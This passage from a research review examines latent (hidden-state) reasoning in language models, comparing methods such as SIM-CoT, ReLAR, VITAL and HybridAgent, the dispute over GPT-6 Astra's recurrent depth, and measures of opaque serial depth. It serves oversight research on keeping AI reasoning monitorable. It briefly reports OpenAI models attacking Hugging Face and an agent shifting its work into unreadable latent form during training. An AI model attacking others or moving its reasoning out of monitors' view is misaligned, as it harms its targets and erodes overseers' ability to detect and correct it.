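| Llama, 1 billion | Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion | CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama, 3 billion | CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

With SIM-CoT, Coconut gains eight or nine points and trains stably with up to eight latent steps. CODI gains much less, and with the two largest models it remains well behind written reasoning. LOTUS, which also trains its latent positions to predict written steps, reached 70.0% with three billion parameters on the same training data. Guidance at each step can apparently help much more than it does in SIM-CoT, but how much it helps depends on the rest of the design.

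The gain for Coconut may also be fragile. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models with several of these methods. With GPT-2, Coconut scored 34.1% and SIM-CoT 33.1%, but with the one-billion-parameter Llama model, SIM-CoT raised accuracy from 33.2% to 39.0%. It isn't clear why their GPT-2 result differs so much from the original. Their CODI score with GPT-2 was also far below the published one (24.6% against 43.7%), so their set-up may not have suited these methods. Each of their results also comes from a single run.

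Stronger supervision may also make a model rely more on its latent steps. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) tests this by adding noise to the latent steps just before the model answers. A Llama model trained with Coconut still solved about 20% of GSM8K problems, compared with 34% without noise, so it must have reached some answers without relying on those steps. On the ProsQA puzzles, noise seriously harmed only CoLaR, the latent method with the strongest supervision. If this holds generally, correcting strongly supervised steps would be more useful because changing them would change the answer, but errors in them would also do more damage.

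Supervision also seems to make the path through the latent steps more regular. Duraipandian and colleagues found that with SIM-CoT, Coconut's peak at the third step disappeared and CODI's moves shrank more quickly. They suggest supervision replaces an exploratory step in Coconut with a fixed one. A fixed step might suit arithmetic better than the category puzzles.

Wei and colleagues also propose keeping the decoder as a diagnostic tool, since it can translate each latent step into an equation. This is more convenient than a list of probable tokens, but the decoder was trained only on correct equations, so it could hide a mistake just as a probe trained on correct runs could. After writing "36 − 8 =", it may well continue with 28 even if the latent step contains 24.

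### Learning to refine a state before answering

A model could instead learn to improve its hidden states without being told what each step should contain. Hsu and Yao (2026), in *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, do this with a method called ReLAR, which they tested mainly on Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters:

1. The model reads the question, and a small network summarises its last-layer hidden states in 256 numbers.
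2. A controller looks at this summary and chooses how many refinements to make, from none to three.
3. For each refinement, a second controller chooses a direction and a distance, and moves the hidden states accordingly. ReLAR then updates the summary.
4. The model answers from a mixture of its original states and the final summary.

During training, the controllers get a reward for each refinement that makes the correct answer *y*\* more probable:

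$$r_t = \log p(y^* \mid x, h_{t+1}) - \log p(y^* \mid x, h_t) - c$$

Here $h_t$ stands for the hidden states after *t* refinements, and *c* is a small penalty that discourages unnecessary refinements. Once trained, the controllers work without knowing the correct answer. This is a practical advantage over the gradient edit by Chang and colleagues, which by definition requires the answer every time.

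On GSM8K, the same model's accuracy was 48.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.5% with ReLAR. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the controllers' choices, since a version with a fixed number of refinements and no learned direction scored 63.8%. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 77.7%. But the fine-tuned model may be a weak baseline there, since Gemma-2B reached 73.5% with just five example questions and answers in its prompt.

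ReLAR probably doesn't repair individual steps. It shifts the hidden states at every position in the question by the same vector, so it can't change one position alone. The refinements also happen before the model starts its answer. They might make the model attend more to the 8 in "removes 8 pencils", but they can't respond to a subtraction that goes wrong later. Hsu and Yao show that the correct answer becomes steadily more probable over the refinements, but the reward trains for this. They acknowledge that the process isn't directly interpretable.

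The GSM8K results may not reflect latent reasoning alone. Fan and colleagues' three-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 38.3% when it had to answer directly. Hsu and Yao's smaller Gemma model scored 48.5%, which suggests that it was writing out some of its working. Their scoring method allows this, because it takes the last number in whatever text the model generates.

### Writing down some of the steps

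If hidden steps are hard to check, a model could write down the most important ones and keep the rest latent. Yu and colleagues' survey lists several such designs. They are usually meant to save time, but the written steps could also act as checkpoints. If a model correctly writes 36 and later incorrectly writes 24, a reader can tell that the subtraction between them probably went wrong, even if the steps in between are unreadable.

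Zhou and colleagues' method, VITAL, comes close to this. A separate program scores the importance of each token in a written solution. VITAL keeps the top 20% of tokens in each step as anchors and replaces every stretch between them with a single latent vector. Training introduces these replacements one solution step at a time. A small added network learns whether the model should write a token or feed its hidden state back at each position. When the trained model reasons, numbers make up a much larger share of its anchors than of ordinary written reasoning.

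With GPT-2, VITAL solved 38.8% of GSM8K problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 34.1% for Coconut and 42.7% for written steps. It used an average of 11.4 tokens and vectors, against 27.6 tokens for written steps. Accuracy also depended on which tokens were used as anchors. With Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy on four arithmetic tests was 65.4% with the most important tokens, 64.1% with random ones and 62.1% with the least important ones. The last figure is about the same as the 62.0% for Coconut, which writes down no anchor tokens.

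In a separate comparison on mathematics and science questions, VITAL averaged 50.8% and written reasoning averaged 49.4%. VITAL's lead came entirely from the science questions. Only VITAL had received reinforcement learning, and it averaged 41.6% before that training.

Zhou and colleagues also added random noise to the hidden states, in a test modelled on the one by Zou and colleagues, and VITAL lost less accuracy than Coconut. This would be expected if each written anchor discards some of the noise, but it doesn't show that people could use the anchors to correct an error. Replacing a wrong 24 with 28 might not be enough, because the model can still attend to earlier vectors that contain the 24. A good experiment would correct only the anchor in some runs, correct it and discard the nearby vectors in others, and compare how many runs in each group reach the right answer.

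*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces HybridAgent, built from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It can run programs and search the web. HybridAgent writes text until it produces a special marker, then reasons by feeding vectors back in as input until a vector is closer to an end marker than to any other token. The researchers made the training data from written solutions, marking some steps as latent and keeping key steps as text. A small network learns to turn each hidden state into a vector close to the input vector of the word that the state replaces.

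Training on correct solutions doesn't fully prepare a model for use, when it has to continue from vectors it has made itself, including imperfect ones. Zou, Qi and colleagues address this by adding a training stage with two passes. In the first, the model reads the correct solution and produces its own vectors for the latent parts. In the second, it continues from those vectors instead of the correct ones. For the 14-billion-parameter model, adding this stage raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 73.8% to 84.2%, though some of the gain may come simply from more training. The stage could make errors less likely to grow, but it doesn't single out vectors from failed runs.

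HybridAgent depends heavily on its latent vectors. Replacing them with vectors from another problem lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.6% to 44.8%. Preventing latent reasoning altogether lowered it only to 80.4%, so a wrong vector can be considerably worse than none. The vectors are also unusually close to words. Replacing each one with the nearest word in the vocabulary lowered the accuracy of the two larger versions by only one or two points. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read or edit them, but it is weak evidence about Coconut, whose vectors are not trained to resemble words.

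### How useful the checkpoints are

Zou, Qi and colleagues are among the few who have tested error-finding in a system that reasons partly in vectors. They collected failed solutions from 560 competition-style problems, hid the latent parts, and asked a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to identify the first wrong visible step and write a hint. The system then tried again with the hint. In a separate condition, it was told only that its answer was wrong.

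| Measure | HybridAgent, 8 billion | Text only, 8 billion | HybridAgent, 14 billion | Text only, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written tokens per problem | 302 | 596 | 284 | 497 |
| Latent steps per problem | 170 | none | 183 | none |
| First visible error found | 99.2% | 94.2% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Extra failures fixed with a hint | 9.1 points | 3.4 points | 5.4 points | 3.5 points |

The last row shows how much more often the agent succeeded with the hint than when told only that it was wrong. Hints based on the visible text can help, even when more than a third of the reasoning is hidden. But the effect is small in absolute terms. Judging by its accuracy, the 8-billion-parameter agent failed on roughly 110 problems, so the hints fixed about ten more than the bare message did. The agent also started again with the hint, rather than changing the faulty step and continuing the solution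 from there.

The scores of 98% and 99% refer to the first *visible* error. If the agent calculates 36 − 8 = 24 in its vectors and then writes "24 × 2 = 48", the judge can at best point to the 24, because the mistake happened in an earlier step hidden from the judge. The scores are also much higher than the 70% to 80% that Wang and colleagues' method reached on school mathematics, where people had marked the errors, so the checking here was probably more lenient.

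Training may also gradually remove the visible checkpoints. During reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter agent moved a growing share of its work into latent mode. The reward covered correct answers, proper formatting and tool use, but not keeping important steps in writing. After training, the agent's visible text still contained more key steps per 100 tokens than an ordinary agent's. But with longer training or different tasks, the steps a reader needs might not stay visible.

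In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), the model instead reasons in a sequence of discrete tokens that aren't ordinary words. Such tokens would be easy to replace one at a time, and small errors would be removed when the model chose each token. But a person would first have to work out what each token means, and its meaning might vary with the context.

### When nobody has the steps

Most of these methods need explicit intermediate steps, which latent reasoning leaves out. Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT, VITAL and HybridAgent all learn from written solutions. Corruption training, as Altabaa and colleagues use it, needs the correct value of every variable after every loop. Such solutions and values are easy to get for school arithmetic. The data behind the SIM-CoT results consists of about 385,000 problems with solutions, generated with GPT-4.

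This objection matters little if the goal is to save time, because a model needs the solutions only once, during training, and can then answer millions of questions with less computation. But it is serious if the goal is reasoning that doesn't fit well into words. Nobody can label the correct third step of a calculation that has no agreed steps, and a model trained to imitate written steps may never discover a better method.

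Reinforcement learning partly solves this problem. *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents HRPO, which mixes hidden states into the model's inputs and needs no written solutions for training. But HRPO still picks a token at every step, so it keeps a full written trace, and its results don't show that purely latent steps can develop this way. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on mathematics and science questions, it averaged 43.0%, compared with 49.4% for ordinary written reasoning. ReLAR also needs no labelled steps, but its reward is based only on the final answer, so training doesn't check whether intermediate values are right.

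### Random damage and real mistakes

A model that can repair random damage may still be unable to repair its own mistakes. When Altabaa and colleagues change 13 to 9, the new value contradicts the equation, so recalculating exposes the error. But if a model misreads "removes 8 pencils" as "removes 12 pencils" and gets 24, it will probably misread the question again when it checks the subtraction, and confirm the 24. Corruption training teaches a model to find values that differ from the ones it calculates, so it doesn't teach the model to find mistakes that it repeats when it recalculates.

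Misleading input could cause mistakes of this kind. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* found that misleading text placed before a question can noticeably change the latent states of text models, especially if it contains numbers. It concludes that compressing reasoning into a few vectors doesn't automatically preserve a longer chain's opportunities to correct errors.

For written reasoning, *DenoiseRL* (2026) trains on more realistic errors, taken from weaker models' failed solutions. It makes the model continue from the openings of these solutions and rewards it for reaching the right answer. A latent version could save the vectors from a model's own failed runs, restart from them, and reward recovery. This would require correct answers to the training problems, but not labelled steps. However, the model might learn to ignore its vectors and solve the problem again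 from the question, which would raise accuracy without teaching it to repair errors.

Whether a person could see a successful repair depends on the model's design. In Altabaa and colleagues' models, the state after each loop consists of named variables and their values, so anyone who recorded these states could watch *d* change from 9 back to 13, or a correct 13 change to 9. ReLAR provides no such record. If its refinements changed an answer from 48 to 56, a person would know that the answer had improved, but not whether the model had fixed the subtraction or had only become more likely to output 56.

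## What is known about deployed models

Most of these experiments used GPT-2 or models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the researchers could record and overwrite any hidden state. The models that most people use are much larger, and outsiders can't see their hidden states. Public knowledge of these larger models comes mainly from press reports, short company statements and the research that companies choose to publish.

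### GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over its design

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some of its layers more than once before it outputs a token. The report relied on an anonymous source, as Hashim notes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023, but he didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that, according to OpenAI researchers, the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. This comes close to confirming that Astra uses recurrent depth, but it doesn't give the number of loops.

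OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't use the factor in Pachocki's statement to calculate a depth. The statement would also be true of a model with no loops and twice as many ordinary layers. It predates GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, so it doesn't establish that model's depth.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, argued that written reasoning has practical value. When several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July, reading what the models had written was one of the few ways to work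 out what had happened.

According to Kahn, several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He asked for an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

A looped model can write out its steps in natural language, as Geiping and colleagues' model does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra's chains of thought among the things the company monitors, so Astra writes out reasoning too. Kahn makes the technique sound more opaque than it is by describing the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language.

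The main reply to the critics is that reusing layers adds hidden computation in much the same way as making a model bigger. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from September 2026, argues that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. Its author guesses that they may be slightly easier to monitor, because sharing weights limits what the layers can compute. The point is fair for someone looking for an error, since both models go through 64 layers of hidden states between one token and the next.

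Adding depth after training is easier with a looped model than with an ordinary one. An ordinary model has to be retrained if layers are added, whereas Geiping and colleagues ran their looped model with 64 loops after training it with an average of about 32. Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could turn up.

It isn't clear that more loops would help a large model. According to an AI-written literature summary in the post, the largest published looped model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and uses only two loops, which its developers present as the efficient choice. The post's author guesses that Astra uses three or four.

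OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause is disputed. Pachocki had already said that this kind of monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, while Redwood Research says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

### Counting hidden steps

Companies need a definition of "depth" before they can make promises about it. Counting layers isn't enough, because new designs make it unclear what a layer is. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure that doesn't depend on layers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations that a model can carry out without producing anything readable.

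A basic operation takes at most two numbers and does something simple with them, such as adding them, multiplying them or picking the larger. Depth is the number of operations in the longest chain where each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of 3, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one. The pencil problem also has a depth of 3, since the subtraction needs the 36 and the last multiplication needs the 28.

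The same function *f* can often be computed in several ways, so the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here *C* is any circuit of basic operations that computes *f*, and *P* is a path through it. Limiting the circuit's size rules out giant tables that list every answer. Finding the true minimum is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the operations in one circuit, which gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound rises from 4,490 with one billion parameters to 11,662 with 27 billion, a 2.6-fold increase for 27 times the parameters.

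In an ordinary model, the count covers a single forward pass, however long the written solution is. Later positions can use hidden states from earlier ones, but a chain of computation can only move up through the layers or forward through the text. It can return to the first layer only through a token, and the count restarts there because people can read the token.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a more specific but fairly permissive rule for what counts as readable. The model must output ordinary tokens whose meanings come from its initial training on human-made material. Coconut's vectors don't qualify. For an ordinary transformer with *N* layers, *d* numbers in each hidden state and a text of *T* tokens, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

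$$N\left(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 T\rceil + 17\right)$$

The brackets mean rounding up. For a looped model, one multiplies the depth of a loop by the number of loops, and for fed-back vectors, the depth of a forward pass by the number of latent steps. With a text of 1,024 tokens, this gives roughly:

| Model | Layers in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary | 12 | 800 |
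| GPT-2 with Coconut, 6 vectors | 72 | 4,800 |
| GPT-2 with 1,000 fed-back vectors | 12,000 | 804,000 |
| Geiping and colleagues' model, 1 loop | 8 | 630 |
| The same model, 32 loops | 132 | 10,400 |
| The same model, 64 loops | 260 | 20,500 |

If a model can feed vectors back into itself without limit, its depth is also unlimited. The same is true if it can store hidden states in a lasting memory, process them further and store them again.

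According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The two groups define their circuits slightly differently, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those for Gemma. Depth has grown so slowly that doubling it through loops would equal years of ordinary growth. An estimate of "within a factor of two" is therefore evidence against an extreme change in design, but it doesn't rule out a significant one.

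The practical effect of doubling a model's depth is hard to estimate. The September post cites research on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks a model could do without writing anything down, where length is the time a task takes a person. If the same held for Astra, doubling its depth would let it do tasks about six times as long. But the post's author warns that the research had several confounding factors, and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers.

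### Why depth doesn't measure error rates

Opaque serial depth limits how long a hidden calculation can run before the model next produces a readable token.

With 32 loops, Geiping and colleagues' model has a depth of about 10,400, yet in Lu and colleagues' tests it solved only 4.9% of GSM8K problems without written steps. Many of these problems need only a handful of operations once the numbers are known. The model had far more depth than that requires, so it presumably failed because it hadn't learned to use the depth for this kind of problem.

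Greater depth could mean fewer errors, if the model uses the extra operations to check its work, or more errors that nobody can trace. The measure can't distinguish between the two. It also doesn't count reasoning steps, since most of the operations are small parts of long sums. Redwood Research acknowledges that the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro also gets a high score because of long chains of operations that involve very little computing.

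A low depth doesn't guarantee that the text is useful. Under the rule by Sheffield and colleagues, tokens count as readable even if later training has made the written reasoning illegible. They chose this rule so that a company can work out the depth before training begins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable token shows only part of the state of a computation and may not explain it.

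Researchers disagree on how low the depth should be. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if no chain of more than 100,000 operations bypasses it. By Roger's count, a forward pass of GPT-3 has a chain of about 400 operations, so a model could run 250 such passes between readable tokens and still meet this standard. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, considers such limits far too high. The circuit complexity specialists Irving consulted said that a limit on depth has to be very low to achieve much. Irving compares setting a loose limit to a company saying that it monitors written reasoning without giving the monitor's error rate.

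### What Anthropic can read in Claude

Anthropic has published much more about the hidden states of its models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens, the tool used to swap "spider" for "ant", to several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each hidden state, the lens lists the words that the state would tend to make the model output, now or later. Only about 25 of these word directions are clearly active at any point. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of states that such small combinations can form. They argue that it works like a shared workspace, where a result from one part of the model is available to many others.

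In one example, Opus 4.5 correctly calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 as 49. The lens showed 21 at the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, then 42 slightly later, and 49 only near the end. Interventions confirmed that these were the depths at which each number affected the result. Someone debugging the pencil problem would hope to see a similar sequence, with 36 followed by 28 and then 56. If Opus had answered 47 and the lens had shown 20 instead of 21, that would have pointed to an error in the first addition.

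The researchers also swapped the unspoken intermediate result in 50 two-step factual questions. The answer that fitted the new intermediate result became the model's first choice 54% of the time with Haiku 4.5, and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The replacement might already have contained the new answer, so the researchers also tried swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate result took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, which is good evidence that the model calculates the answer from the intermediate result.

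A correction might not have to change much of the hidden state. In a related test with 90 questions, the J-space accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation in the researchers' representation of the intermediate result. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. However, the researchers made the swaps at every position in the text and across many layers, so they showed that a concept affects the answer, but not that someone could find the one place where it went wrong.

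In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a way the lens doesn't capture. Either would make it hard to replace 24 with 28.

### Calculations that the lens misses

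Researchers can sometimes use the lens to read and change numbers in a model's latent reasoning, depending on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many characters a line of text contained, it answered 46. After the researchers replaced the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, it answered 65. When it only had to continue the text with lines of the same length, no count appeared in the lens, and the same swap didn't affect where it broke the line. The model must have used the line length, but not in a form that the lens could read or change.

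A mistake in this kind of automatic processing could leave no sign in the lens. The lens can also show a word that the output doesn't depend on. With a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. A wrong word in the lens might therefore not be the cause of a wrong answer.

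Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected a multiple-choice knowledge test. On GSM8K, the model lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This suggests writing out the steps makes Claude rely less on hidden intermediate results, so fewer errors would be visible only in hidden states.

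Another experiment is relevant to the theory that small errors build up unless the model picks a word. The researchers replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state changed gradually with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. So Claude seems to settle on one reading of some ambiguous inputs without writing anything. This could remove small errors, but it could also turn an uncertain reading into a definite wrong one.

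None of this applies directly to Astra. The lens uses one fixed conversion for each layer, averaged over many texts. In a looped model, the same layer runs several times and may hold different kinds of information each time, so the lens would probably need a separate conversion for each loop.

### Has anyone repaired a deployed model's reasoning?

The swap experiments, like the Texas example, started from correct answers, whereas a repair would have to start from a wrong answer the model produced by itself.

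Gurnee and colleagues come closest to studying errors in a test where they began the model's reply with a false statement, such as one that named the wrong capital city. Words such as "false" and "despite" then became prominent in the lens, and the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. This suggests that the lens could help detect errors, but the mistake was in text that the model could read, so the test doesn't show whether the lens would reveal a mistake that began in a hidden state.

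Their main experiments don't include a case in which someone traced a model's wrong answer to a hidden step and corrected the answer by changing that step. OpenAI's public statements about Astra don't describe one either. Someone may have done this elsewhere, or inside a company without publishing it. Anthropic has released the code for its lens, so outsiders can try this on open models, but they can't read or overwrite the hidden states of Claude or Astra.
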